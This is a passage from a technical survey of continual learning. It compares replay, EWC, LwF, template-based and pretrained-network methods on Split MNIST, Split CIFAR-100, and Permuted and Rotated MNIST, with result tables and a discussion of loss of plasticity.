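Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) stores the same images but uses them only to check each training step. It calculates the step that would most reduce the loss on the new images and, if that step would increase the loss on the stored images, removes the part that does so. A-GEM never trains the network to classify the stored images better.

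When privacy rules or other constraints prevent storing old data, a generative model can produce substitutes. Deep generative replay trains such a model alongside the classifier and uses a saved copy of the classifier to label the generated images. The generative model also learns one context at a time, so it too needs replay to avoid forgetting. Brain-inspired replay is a more elaborate version that, on Split CIFAR-100, generates hidden-layer activations instead of whole images.

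### Classification by stored templates

iCaRL classifies images using templates, which are stored summaries of each class. It makes a template by passing the stored images of a class through a network and averaging their features, the activity levels of the network's last hidden layer. It assigns a new image to the class with the nearest template. It also replays the stored images during training so that the features remain useful for old classes.

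The generative classifier trains a separate small generative model for every class. It calculates how likely each model is to produce a new image and picks the class with the highest value. Each model trains only on its own class, so learning a new class can't damage the model of an old one. Van de Ven and colleagues tested both template methods only in class-incremental learning, where this separation is most useful.

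### The 2022 results

The table gives the final average accuracy, in per cent, of the two baselines and of at least one method from each family.

| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR, task | CIFAR, domain | CIFAR, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – | – |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
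| SI | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Experience replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.8 | – | – | 46.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The lowest scores are close to what a network would get if it classified only the last pair of digits correctly. Such a network scores 20% in class-incremental Split MNIST. In the domain-incremental version, it can still guess between two answers for the first four pairs, so it scores (100 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 5 = 60%. EWC scores 20.6% and 63.0%, respectively.

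The same reasoning works for Split CIFAR-100. The separate networks, each covering only ten classes, average about 77%. A network that did equally well on the last context and got everything else wrong would score 7.7%, the same as the fine-tuning baseline's class-incremental score. If it guessed at random among ten answers for the first nine contexts, it would score (77 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 16.7%, a little below the baseline's actual domain-incremental score of 18.4%.

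Replay performed much better. In domain-incremental Split CIFAR-100, it closed 72% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, compared with 11% for EWC. Making replay more complex usually didn't help. A-GEM uses the same stored images as experience replay and needs more computation, but it scored 65% in class-incremental Split MNIST, compared with 89% for experience replay.

The accuracy of replay from generated images depended heavily on the data. Deep generative replay reached 90% in class-incremental Split MNIST but only 10% on Split CIFAR-100, where realistic images are much harder to produce. The generative classifier did best on Split CIFAR-100, at 47%, close to the 50% for joint training. Its models only had to generate features from the frozen layers on that benchmark.

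Forgetting accounts for only part of the decline from left to right in the table. The accuracy of joint training also falls, from 79% to 50% on Split CIFAR-100, when the number of possible answers rises from ten to 100. It is slightly lower still in the domain-incremental version, probably because each answer there covers ten unrelated classes.

#### A fairer baseline when the task is known

In the task-incremental version, van de Ven and colleagues consider separate networks a more appropriate baseline than fine-tuning. Every method in the table looks successful compared with fine-tuning, but only LwF and brain-inspired replay scored higher than separate networks. On Split MNIST, the differences were too small to matter. On Split CIFAR-100, LwF and brain-inspired replay reached 78.6% and 79.1%, compared with 76.8% for separate networks.

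On Split CIFAR-100, EWC scored 15 percentage points higher than fine-tuning but slightly lower than using a separate network for each context. EWC prevented most of the forgetting, but the network gained nothing overall from sharing weights between contexts.

### Why protecting weights is not enough

In class-incremental learning, a network can keep an old distinction and still give the wrong answer. For example, a network trained on 0s and 1s, then on 2s and 3s, may still be able to tell a 0 from a 1 and yet classify every 0 as a 2.

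Training on twos and threes easily produces this result. Each output unit has a bias, a constant added to its score for every image. Raising the biases for "2" and "3" reduces the loss in the second context, and the batches contain no zeros or ones on which it would increase the loss. EWC does little to prevent this. At the end of the first context, the network gave "2" almost no probability, so small changes to that unit's bias barely affected its predictions. The bias therefore has low Fisher information, and EWC treats it as unimportant.

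As a general explanation, Van de Ven and colleagues hypothesize that distinguishing classes from different contexts requires comparing them. A network that stays able to tell 0 from 1 while learning to tell 2 from 3 doesn't learn from this to tell 1 from 2. Replay makes the comparison during training, because its batches contain both ones and twos. Methods that use templates make it at test time, when they measure how well the image matches each class.

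Domain-incremental learning doesn't require this comparison, so EWC must fail there for another reason. In task-incremental Split MNIST, each pair of digits has its own output weights, so the network can use the hidden-layer features differently for each pair. In the domain-incremental version, all five pairs share two output units. The weights leading to those units are important for the old pairs, but they are also the ones the network most needs to change to learn a new pair. A strong penalty prevents the network from learning the new pair, and a weak one lets it forget the old pairs. The researchers searched for the best penalty strength, λ, and the best compromise gave 63% accuracy.

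The other scores suggest that storing old images helps more than any constraint on the weights. LwF, which constrains the network's outputs on new images, reached 71%. FROMP, which constrains its outputs on stored old images, reached 85%. Experience replay, which stored as many old images as FROMP but trained on them directly, reached 94%.

Split MNIST is an extreme case because each new domain contains different digits in arbitrary groups. EWC can do much better when the domains differ in another way, as in domain-incremental permuted MNIST, where it scored 94% in van de Ven and Tolias's 2019 experiments.

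### Plain rehearsal and other simple methods

Earlier experiments on Split MNIST showed the same pattern. In 2019, van de Ven and Tolias reported that EWC scored 98.6%, 64.0% and 20.0% in the task-, domain- and class-incremental versions. Hsu and colleagues had obtained 97.7%, 58.9% and 19.8% in 2018. They also showed that very simple methods could perform well.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
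|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with Adam | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| Fine-tuning with Adagrad | 98.1 | 58.1 | 19.8 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Plain rehearsal, 1,100 images | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 98.4 | 96.2 | 92.2 |
| Deep generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 |
| Plain rehearsal, 4,400 compressed images | 99.6 | 97.1 | 95.6 |

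Plain rehearsal, another name for experience replay, came within about one and a half percentage points of gradient episodic memory and deep generative replay in all three versions. To make the comparison fair, Hsu and colleagues limited storage to the space SI and a variant of EWC use for two extra numbers per weight, which holds about 1,100 images. Storing each pixel in 8 bits instead of 32 makes room for four times as many images, and with those, plain rehearsal scored higher than gradient episodic memory and deep generative replay in every version.

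The top rows of the table also weaken the case for EWC in task-incremental learning. Switching from Adam to Adagrad, another rule for setting the size of each training step, raised the fine-tuning baseline from 93.5% to 98.1%, above EWC's score. Hsu and colleagues suggest this is because Adagrad makes smaller changes to weights that past contexts used often. A penalty that treated every weight as equally important also did slightly better than EWC, so weighting by Fisher information brought no benefit here.

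EWC is also hard to tune. Hsu and colleagues found a wide gap between its best and worst results, depending on the strength of the penalty, λ. Van de Ven and Tolias needed values of λ several orders of magnitude larger than usual to make it work on task-incremental Split MNIST, which may be why some earlier studies had reported that it failed there. They explained that telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients of the loss, and therefore the Fisher information, are tiny by the end of each context.

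### Later tests without pretrained networks

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) examines this problem with tiny slopes in more detail. When importance is calculated from the correct answer, the importance of the correct class's output weights is proportional to (p − 1)², where p is the probability the network gives that class. EWC therefore protects what the network has learned less as the network becomes more confident in it. The factor is 0.01 when p is 0.9 and 0.000001 when p is 0.999.

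Their remedy is to reverse the sign of all the scores when calculating importance, so that a confident right answer produces a large slope instead of a small one. They tested it on class-incremental CIFAR-100 with a larger, randomly initialized network. Ordinary EWC reached 17.8% accuracy with five contexts, 10.6% with ten and 5.5% with twenty, close to the 20%, 10% and 5% a network would get by classifying only the last context correctly. With ten contexts, the corrected version reached 29.4%. The way EWC measured importance therefore explains part of its failure, but the corrected version still misclassified most images.

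Replay's advantage in class-incremental learning extends beyond images. *Class Incremental Learning for Algorithm Selection* (2025) trained models to choose the best algorithm for packing items into bins, introducing the possible choices in two groups. After training on the second group, models using EWC, SI or LwF had less than 1% accuracy on the first group and about 46% overall. Models using replay had 74% accuracy on the first group and 82% overall, compared with 88% overall for the upper reference point. Replay is the most popular approach in the field, according to *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026).

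In task-incremental learning, recent results favour LwF over EWC. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared 18 methods on recognising radar signals. LwF was the best of the methods without replay, while EWC and SI were indistinguishable. A-GEM learned each task but failed to retain it.

*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found a larger difference on CIFAR-10 in two stages. After training on the second stage, accuracy on the first fell from 91.4% to 90.8% with LwF and from 72.3% to 46.1% with EWC. EWC has no earlier task to protect during the first stage, so its lower starting accuracy probably reflects the training settings. The 26-point fall still shows that EWC's near-perfect score on task-incremental Split MNIST doesn't carry over to every dataset.

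### Pretrained networks

Many recent methods start from a large network that has already learned general features from a huge dataset. This changes the results most in class-incremental learning, where templates become very effective. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, describe a method that never changes the pretrained network at all. The network turns each input into a list of features x. For each class m, the computer stores the average list μ(m), together with one matrix S, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary together. It then picks the class with the highest score:

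score(m) = xᵀ S⁻¹ μ(m) − ½ μ(m)ᵀ S⁻¹ μ(m).

This amounts to finding the nearest class average, using a distance that gives less weight to features that vary a lot within classes. It assumes that all classes are equally common. The averages and the matrix are built from sums over the training examples, so they don't depend on the order in which the classes arrive, and the method can't forget.

Momeni and Liu report results on CLINC, a dataset of 150 kinds of request to a dialogue system, introduced to the model in ten stages. The fine-tuning baseline scored 42.1% and EWC 45.7%. Choosing the class with the nearest average scored 83.6%, and the formula above scored 93.7%. An extended version that combines several models reached 96.6%, slightly more than the 95.3% for joint training. On CIFAR-100, with a pretrained image network, the extended version scored 84.2% and joint training 85.5%.

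Momeni and Liu conclude that class-incremental learning is ready for practical use. Their evidence is strong for text, but it comes from tests of their own method, which depends on the frozen network already having features that separate the new classes. They acknowledge that the network may lack such features for a specialised field, and suggest first training it further on data from that field.

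Pretraining also makes EWC partly effective. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, including van de Ven, 2026) combined EWC with low-rank adaptation, which freezes a pretrained layer and learns a correction to it as the product of two much smaller matrices. On class-incremental CIFAR-100 in ten stages, the fine-tuning baseline scored 79.1%, this version of EWC 87.9% and joint training 92.8%. EWC thus closed 64% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, compared with about 1% in the 2022 experiments.

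The conclusion that EWC fails almost completely in class-incremental learning therefore doesn't hold for pretrained networks. The high absolute scores may be inflated, though, because Zheng and colleagues used a network trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K, a very large collection. Momeni and Liu warn that such a network may already have learned some of the classes later presented as "new", so they used image networks trained without labels. That prior knowledge would raise all three scores above, so it doesn't explain why EWC did better than fine-tuning.

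Knowing the task helps even when nothing is forgotten. In *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested a pretrained image network in all three scenarios. They adapted it to the first context only, then froze it and added class averages as new classes arrived. On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, this method scored 97.6% when the network was given the task identity and 87.6% when it had to choose among all 100 classes. The frozen network can't forget, so the ten-point difference comes from having to choose among more classes.

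For domain-incremental learning, the same study kept separate class averages for each domain and used those from the domain that looked most similar to the input. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, this scored 66.3%, only slightly more than the 65.0% for the pretrained network without adaptation. The study gives no joint-training score, so it's hard to tell how much room for improvement remains. Zheng and colleagues leave domain-incremental tests of their version of EWC to future work. They suspect that changes in visual style limit the method, because it fell behind some rival methods on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of familiar objects.

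The best method for domain-incremental learning also depends on how much the domains differ. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) compared EWC, replay and a combination of the two on intensive-care records from different parts of the United States. Ordinary sequential training beat all three at predicting when patients in the Northeast would deteriorate, because the new records closely resembled those the model was trained on first.

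## Permuted MNIST and Rotated MNIST

How well a method copes with a new domain depends partly on how much that domain differs from the old ones. Two benchmarks made from MNIST represent opposite extremes of this difference. In Permuted MNIST, each new context looks like random dots to a network trained on the previous one, while in Rotated MNIST the digits can turn by only a few degrees between contexts. Both benchmarks keep the same ten digit labels throughout, so in their usual form they are domain-incremental.

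### Scrambling the pixels

Each context in permuted MNIST uses one random reordering of the pixel positions, called a permutation, for every training and test image. The labels stay the same, so a scrambled 7 is still labeled 7. The next context uses the same images with a new permutation.

A 3 by 3 image, with its pixels numbered from left to right and top to bottom, is small enough to permute by hand. A crude "1" fills the middle column (pixels 2, 5 and 8), and a crude "7" fills the top row and the right-hand column (pixels 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9). If the random reordering is 5, 9, 1, 3, 8, 6, 2, 4, 7, the first pixel of the new image is a copy of old pixel 5, the second is a copy of old pixel 9, and so on. In the table, slashes separate the rows of each image.

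| Digit | Original | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | 0 1 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 / 0 1 0 / 1 0 0 |
| "7" | 1 1 1 / 0 0 1 / 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 / 1 0 1 / 1 0 0 |

Neither scrambled image looks like a digit, but the scrambling loses no information. The "1" still has three filled pixels, the "7" has five, and they still overlap in one pixel. A 3 by 3 image has 9! = 362,880 possible reorderings. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 10^1930 for full-sized MNIST images, so an experimenter won't run out of contexts.

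### Why every context is equally hard

In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and nothing in the design marks two pixels as neighbours. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every pixel x(i) by a weight w(i) and adds up the results. Let π(i) be the old pixel that supplies new pixel i, so that the scrambled image is x′(i) = x(π(i)). If the weights move in the same way, with w′(i) = w(π(i)), then

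Σ w′(i) x′(i) = Σ w(π(i)) x(π(i)) = Σ w(j) x(j),

because the sum contains the same terms in a different order.

A unit that detects the crude "1" could have a weight of +1 on pixels 2, 5 and 8 and −1 on the rest. It gives the original "1" a total of 3 and the "7" a total of −3. With the same weights, it gives the scrambled "1" a total of −1. Reordering the weights to match the scrambled pixels restores the totals to 3 and −3. If every unit in the first layer is adjusted this way, the later layers receive the same inputs as before, so changing the first layer alone can compensate for the scrambling.

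All contexts are therefore equally hard for a network that starts from scratch, because its initial weights are independent random numbers from one distribution, and any reordering of them is an equally likely starting point. If a network does worse on its four-hundredth context than on its first, the reason is not that the later context is harder.

Retaining several contexts at once is harder because the same first layer has to handle several pixel permutations. A unit whose weights suit one permutation responds more or less arbitrarily to images from another.

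Convolutional networks, the usual choice for photographs, lose their advantage on permuted MNIST. They slide small filters, perhaps 5 by 5 pixels, across the image and use the same weights at every position. This works because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same edge or stroke, and the same stroke can appear anywhere. Permuting the pixels destroys both regularities. Rearranging a filter's weights can't restore them, because the pixels of a stroke are now far apart, in a different pattern for each part of the image.

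### From remapped strokes to a test of forgetting

Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) used permuted MNIST with only two contexts in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* to study how forgetting depends on the relation between an old problem and a new one. They tested a pair of similar problems (judging reviews of two kinds of Amazon product) and a pair of dissimilar ones (judging reviews and classifying digits). The third pair was permuted MNIST, in which the problem stays the same and only the input format changes. They compared this to learning Italian after Spanish, where the learner already understands a verb's second person and only needs to attach new words to it.

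A network that learned in this way would keep its detectors for pen strokes and connect them to new pixels, so its first layer would change while its later layers stayed the same. Goodfellow and colleagues saw no noticeable change in the first-layer weights of their best network, which suggested that the higher layers had adapted instead. This evidence is thin because they inspected only one network, by eye. They had also chosen it for its combined accuracy on both contexts, which would tend to favour a network whose first layer had changed little.

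A later study, *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019), found nearly the opposite in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on ten contexts. Only 11 units in the second hidden layer remained active, and the weights from those units to the output didn't change from one context to the next. The layers below must therefore have been unscrambling the images, so networks can evidently handle a reordering in more than one way. The training method, variational continual learning (VCL), may have held the output weights in place, because like EWC it discourages changes to weights that earlier contexts have determined.

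Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) used permuted MNIST to test forgetting when they introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Earlier attempts had achieved reasonable results on at most two reorderings of the pixels. Kirkpatrick and colleagues first trained a network on three in turn. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first reordering fell as soon as training on the second began. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected accuracy on the first better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. EWC kept accuracy high on both, and its errors grew only modestly on longer sequences.

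They also measured how much two contexts relied on the same weights, using the Fisher information that EWC uses to calculate each weight's importance. When they scrambled only a central 8-by-8-pixel square, about 8% of the image, the two contexts depended on similar weights throughout the network. When they scrambled a 26-by-26 square, about 86% of the image, the overlap shrank in the layers near the input but remained in the layers near the output. This fits the idea that a network needs separate weights to process each pixel order but can share the weights that turn strokes into digits.

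### Three versions and their scores

Permuted MNIST can be used in all three scenarios. In the task-incremental version, the network is given the reordering and must identify the digit. In the domain-incremental version, it must identify the digit without being given the reordering. In the class-incremental version, it must identify both the digit and the reordering, so ten contexts produce 100 classes, and a 3 under the fourth reordering is a different class from a 3 under the fifth. The domain-incremental version is the most natural and is a pure case of covariate shift.

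Van de Ven and Tolias ran all three versions with ten contexts in 2019. They padded each image to 32 by 32 pixels with a blank border, scrambled all 1,024 pixel positions, and used a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives final average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
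| EWC | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| SI | 94.8 | 95.3 | 29.3 |
| LwF | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 |
| Deep generative replay | 92.5 | 95.1 | 92.2 |
| Joint training | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

On domain-incremental Permuted MNIST, EWC closed 83% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, but in the same study it closed only 12% on domain-incremental Split MNIST. Anyone who had tested EWC only on Permuted MNIST would have expected it to handle new domains well in general.

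Knowing the reordering helped surprisingly little, raising EWC's score by less than half a point. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest this is because their network used the task identity only to choose an output head, whereas information about a reordering is most useful near the input. Every method improved when they added context-dependent gating, which supports this explanation.

Joint training scored 97.6% whether or not the network had to name the reordering, so naming it barely affects accuracy when all the data are available together. EWC's fall to 25.0% in the class-incremental version therefore doesn't mean that the reordering is hard to recognise. MNIST images have blank margins, and each reordering scatters the blank pixels to different places, which probably makes the reordering easy to identify.

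Much of the fall comes from when the output units are added. Experimenters usually add the units for a class when the class first appears. Hsu and colleagues also tried including all 100 units from the beginning, so that early training lowered the scores of the units for future classes. EWC's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 92.0%, and the fine-tuning baseline's rose from 14.0% to 42.3%. On class-incremental Split MNIST, EWC's accuracy stayed at 19.8% after the same change. A high class-incremental score on permuted MNIST may therefore depend on knowing in advance how many classes will arrive.

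#### Why learning without forgetting made things worse

In the domain-incremental version, LwF scored 72.6%, six points below a network with no protection against forgetting. LwF relies on a saved copy of the network's outputs for the new images. These outputs are useful on Split MNIST because different digits share strokes. On permuted MNIST, the copy has learned only earlier reorderings, so its outputs for newly reordered images are close to arbitrary. Van de Ven and Tolias say LwF likely failed because random reordering leaves the inputs of different contexts uncorrelated.

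The copy's arbitrary answers also conflict with the correct labels. In the tenth context, the loss gives the correct labels a weight of 1/10 and the copy's answers a weight of 9/10. Suppose that, for a scrambled 3, the copy assigns a probability of 0.1 to "3" and 0.3 to "8". Ignoring the softening that LwF applies to the probabilities, the loss on this image is lowest when the network assigns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 to "3" and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to "8", so training on this image favours the wrong digit.

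This conflict can't be the whole explanation, because LwF also did worse than fine-tuning, by 12 points, in the task-incremental version, where old and new answers had separate output heads. In that version the harm must come through the shared hidden layers, which have to reproduce meaningless answers while they learn the new context.

### Optimisers and network size

Choices that have little to do with forgetting can change scores on permuted MNIST as much as a method designed to prevent it. Hsu and colleagues obtained these results in their own ten-context experiments on the domain-incremental version:

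| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with Adam | 74.1 |
| Fine-tuning with plain gradient descent | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuning with Adagrad | 92.0 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 91.1 |
| EWC | 91.0 |
| Plain rehearsal, about 4,000 images | 95.2 |
| Joint training | 97.9 |

Switching an unprotected network from Adam to Adagrad added 18 points and brought it above EWC. An equal penalty on all weights had failed in the experiment by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, but it matched EWC once Hsu and colleagues tuned its strength. Most of their baselines did roughly as well or better on permuted MNIST compared with Split MNIST, even though permuted MNIST had more contexts and classes, and they concluded that permuting the pixels produces the easier problem.

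Network size matters too. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* collects published scores for ten contexts, in which EWC reached 97% with 2,000 units in each hidden layer but 84% with 100. The larger network has about 5.6 million weights, roughly sixty times as many as the smaller one. However, the two scores come from different research groups, and the group that reported 84% also reported only 63% for EWC on task-incremental Split MNIST, where van de Ven and Tolias reported 98.6%. Poor tuning may therefore explain part of the difference between 97% and 84%.

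A cleaner comparison comes from within the 2019 study, where widening the first hidden layer from 100 units to 250 raised VCL's accuracy from 93% to 95.5%. The study concludes that permuted MNIST mainly tests a network's capacity, and recommends hidden layers of 100 or 256 units and at least ten contexts. Many published scores can't be compared with one another because the experiments didn't use these settings.

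### Do scrambled images make forgetting too easy to prevent?

Farquhar and Gal object that real changes in conditions almost never resemble a random reordering of pixels. When a Mars rover drives onto looser soil, its sensors are still wired the same way, and the new terrain looks so similar to the old that the model makes confident mistakes. In permuted MNIST, a new context looks unlike anything the network has seen, so its predictions are uncertain.

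They argue that this uncertainty protects old weights. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of output k is p(k) − y(k), where y(k) is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. If a network is shown a 7 and gives "1" a probability of 0.99, the slope for "1" is 0.99, and training sharply lowers the score of an output that the network needs for recognising old images. If the network instead gives all ten digits a probability of 0.1, the slope for "1" is only 0.1. EWC and VCL limit changes to old weights with a penalty that doesn't depend on how wrong the new predictions are, so the penalty outweighs the effect of small errors but not that of large errors early in training.

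Farquhar and Gal tested this by training a network with VCL on one context and observing it as it began training on a second. The permuted test used ordinary MNIST followed by a scrambled version, and the split test used the digits 0 to 4 followed by 5 to 9. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p(k) log p(k), which is 0 when the network is certain and 2.30 (in natural logarithms) when it gives ten digits equal probability. Early in the second context, average entropy was 0.453 in the permuted test and 0.003 in the split test. Over the first 15 batches, the gradients in the final layer were also much smaller in the permuted test, both in absolute terms and relative to the penalty.

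The entropies differ by a factor of 150, but this overstates the difference in the gradients on the weights. An entropy of 0.453 corresponds to giving one digit a probability of 83% and another 17%, which is still fairly confident. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct digit's logit also barely depends on the kind of error. It is −0.9 if the network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, and about −1 if the network is confidently wrong.

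A larger problem is that the split test changes two things at once. The images in its second context look more like those in the first than scrambled images do, but they also belong to new classes. After training only on 0 to 4, the network has learned never to answer "7", so it will get a 7 wrong however familiar the image looks. New classes also change the slopes. If a network gives every digit a probability of 0.1 on a balanced batch of scrambled images, the slope for "1" is −0.9 on the tenth of the images that show a 1 and +0.1 on the rest, so the average is zero. In the second context of the split test, "1" is never correct, so all its slopes have the same sign.

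Farquhar and Gal's follow-up experiment also counts against the simplest form of their explanation, that the penalty is merely too weak beside the large slopes. They made the penalty 10, 100 and 1,000 times stronger on class-incremental Split MNIST, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. They concluded that the penalty also pulls the weights in the wrong direction.

Their broader warning still holds despite these objections. EWC does far worse on domain-incremental Split MNIST than on permuted MNIST, even though Split MNIST adds no new output labels in that setting. In the 2019 domain-incremental experiments, EWC beat LwF by 22 points on permuted MNIST, but LwF beat EWC by 71.5% to 64.0% on Split MNIST. LwF relies on new images resembling old ones, and permuting the pixels removes that resemblance. A method's rank on permuted MNIST is therefore a poor guide to its rank on domains that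 look alike, such as scans from two hospitals.

### Rotated MNIST

Rotated MNIST replaces the scrambling with a rotation. Neighbouring pixels stay together, a 4 turned by 10 degrees still looks like a 4, and the experimenter can choose how much changes between contexts. The ten answers stay the same, so the benchmark also avoids the flaw in Farquhar and Gal's comparison. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) credits the benchmark to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato and calls it more practical and meaningful than permuted MNIST.

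Forgetting was gradual in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with twenty rotations. After training on all of them without protection against forgetting, the network scored 21% on the first rotation, 35% on the sixth, 52% on the tenth and 76% on the sixteenth. Its best score was 78% on the eighteenth, compared with 70% on the last, probably because training on the rotations on both sides of the eighteenth had helped. Earlier training also helped with new rotations. Just before the network trained on a new rotation, its accuracy on that rotation was already 43 percentage points higher, on average, than an untrained network's.

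In Rotated MNIST, the rotation angle controls the difficulty. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) trained networks first on upright digits and then on rotated ones, and found that accuracy on the upright digits fell as the angle grew. The paper's method, OGD, removes the part of each training step that would change the network's answers to old examples. It performed about as well as A-GEM in this two-context test. With five contexts, from 0 to 40 degrees, it did better than the other methods on the three middle rotations.

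*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020) used a longer sequence and found a different ranking. It trained networks on fifteen rotations in turn, then tested them on each. OGD+ is a modified version of OGD.

| Method | 1st rotation | 5th | 10th | 15th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 76.1% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| OGD+ | 65.4% | 83.9% | 93.9% | 95.6% |
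| OGD | 41.7% | 68.7% | 92.5% | 95.8% |

The three methods perform almost equally on the most recent rotations, but A-GEM leads OGD by 34 points on the first rotation. A test with only a few small rotations would not have shown this gap.

Some versions also vary the angle within a context. In *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory* (2023), each of twenty domains spans 9 degrees, and each image is rotated by a random angle within that range, so the domains together cover all angles from 0 to 180 degrees. The paper's method reached an average accuracy of 86.6%, compared with 84.3% for the best rival, and reduced forgetting from 13.7% to 8.5%.

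The name "Rotated MNIST" covers quite different sequences of contexts. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (2020) used 23 contexts, each with its own random angle between 0 and 180 degrees, so the change from one context to the next could be large. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) used five evenly spaced angles from 0 to 60 degrees to test a network that consults a memory of stored images instead of changing its weights. Scores from sequences this different aren't comparable.

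Wide rotations can also make labels ambiguous, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If a sequence runs to 180 degrees and the network doesn't know the angle, nearly identical images can have different correct labels. The sequence then includes some concept shift as well as covariate shift, and even joint training can't remove all the errors. Limiting rotations to 60 degrees largely avoids this.

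### Loss of plasticity

Much of the work with permuted MNIST in 2025 and 2026 has tested whether a network can still learn new contexts after training on hundreds of others, regardless of how well it remembers them. Dohare and colleagues call the decline in this ability *loss of plasticity*. They argue that some earlier evidence for it was unreliable. In experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, for instance, each context added new output units, and most of the apparent decline disappeared when the old units were removed. Permuted MNIST keeps the same ten outputs, and its contexts are equally hard, so a steady fall in accuracy on new contexts reflects a change in the network.

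Online Permuted MNIST is a version of Permuted MNIST with 800 contexts. The network receives each context's 60,000 training images once, one at a time, for a total of 48 million images, with no signal when the context changes. Networks with three hidden layers lost plasticity across a range of learning rates, network sizes and context lengths.

In principle, later contexts should be easier to learn. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) point out in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that once a learner knows the digits, the only new information in a context is the reordering. With 10^1930 possible reorderings, that is about 6,400 bits, roughly the size of one uncompressed MNIST image. A learner with unlimited memory could store the original images, work out the reordering from new examples and look up the labels. Ordinary networks don't exploit this,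 and they get worse over long sequences.

The effect also occurs without scrambling. Dohare and colleagues also built a sequence of 2,000 contexts from ImageNet photographs, each requiring the network to tell two classes apart. Accuracy on the current pair fell from 89% on an early context to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers.

Some advice from the two-context experiments of 2013 fails on sequences this long. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended always training with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, because it gave the best balance between remembering the old context and learning the new one. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout and Adam made loss of plasticity significantly worse, while a penalty on large weights reduced it. Their own method, continual backpropagation, gives new random weights to a small fraction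 of little-used units during training and appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely.

One suspected cause is units that stop responding. In a common type of unit, the output and its slope are both zero whenever the weighted sum of the inputs is negative. If the sum is negative for every image, gradient descent can no longer change the unit's incoming weights. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) links loss of plasticity to a steady downward drift in these sums. Over 500 contexts of permuted MNIST, averaged over ten runs, an unmodified network's accuracy declined at a learning rate of 0.001. Two remedies aimed at the drift slowed the decline but didn't stop it. One of them, a new type of unit called kunekune, had 92.0% accuracy at context 400 and 91.8% at context 500. A competing method that keeps weights near their starting values had 91.3% and 91.9%, so neither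 is clearly better.

Other recent studies vary the length of the test and the kind of network:

- *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) again found a consistent fall in test accuracy in a network with three layers of 2,000 units, and tried a Transformer with replay as a remedy.
- *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) used 1,000 contexts, a network of only 100 hidden units and no stored images. Its main measure of the ability to keep learning is average accuracy on the last five contexts.
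- *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (2026) tested networks that change size during training, with 10,000 or 40,000 images per context.

All these tests switch abruptly from one reordering to the next. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, asked how much of the decline comes from the abruptness itself. They blended each image's old and new scrambled forms,

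x = (1 − α) × old form + α × new form,

and raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps. In another version, they left the images alone and gradually replaced old examples with new ones. Across four benchmarks, gradual change greatly reduced loss of plasticity.

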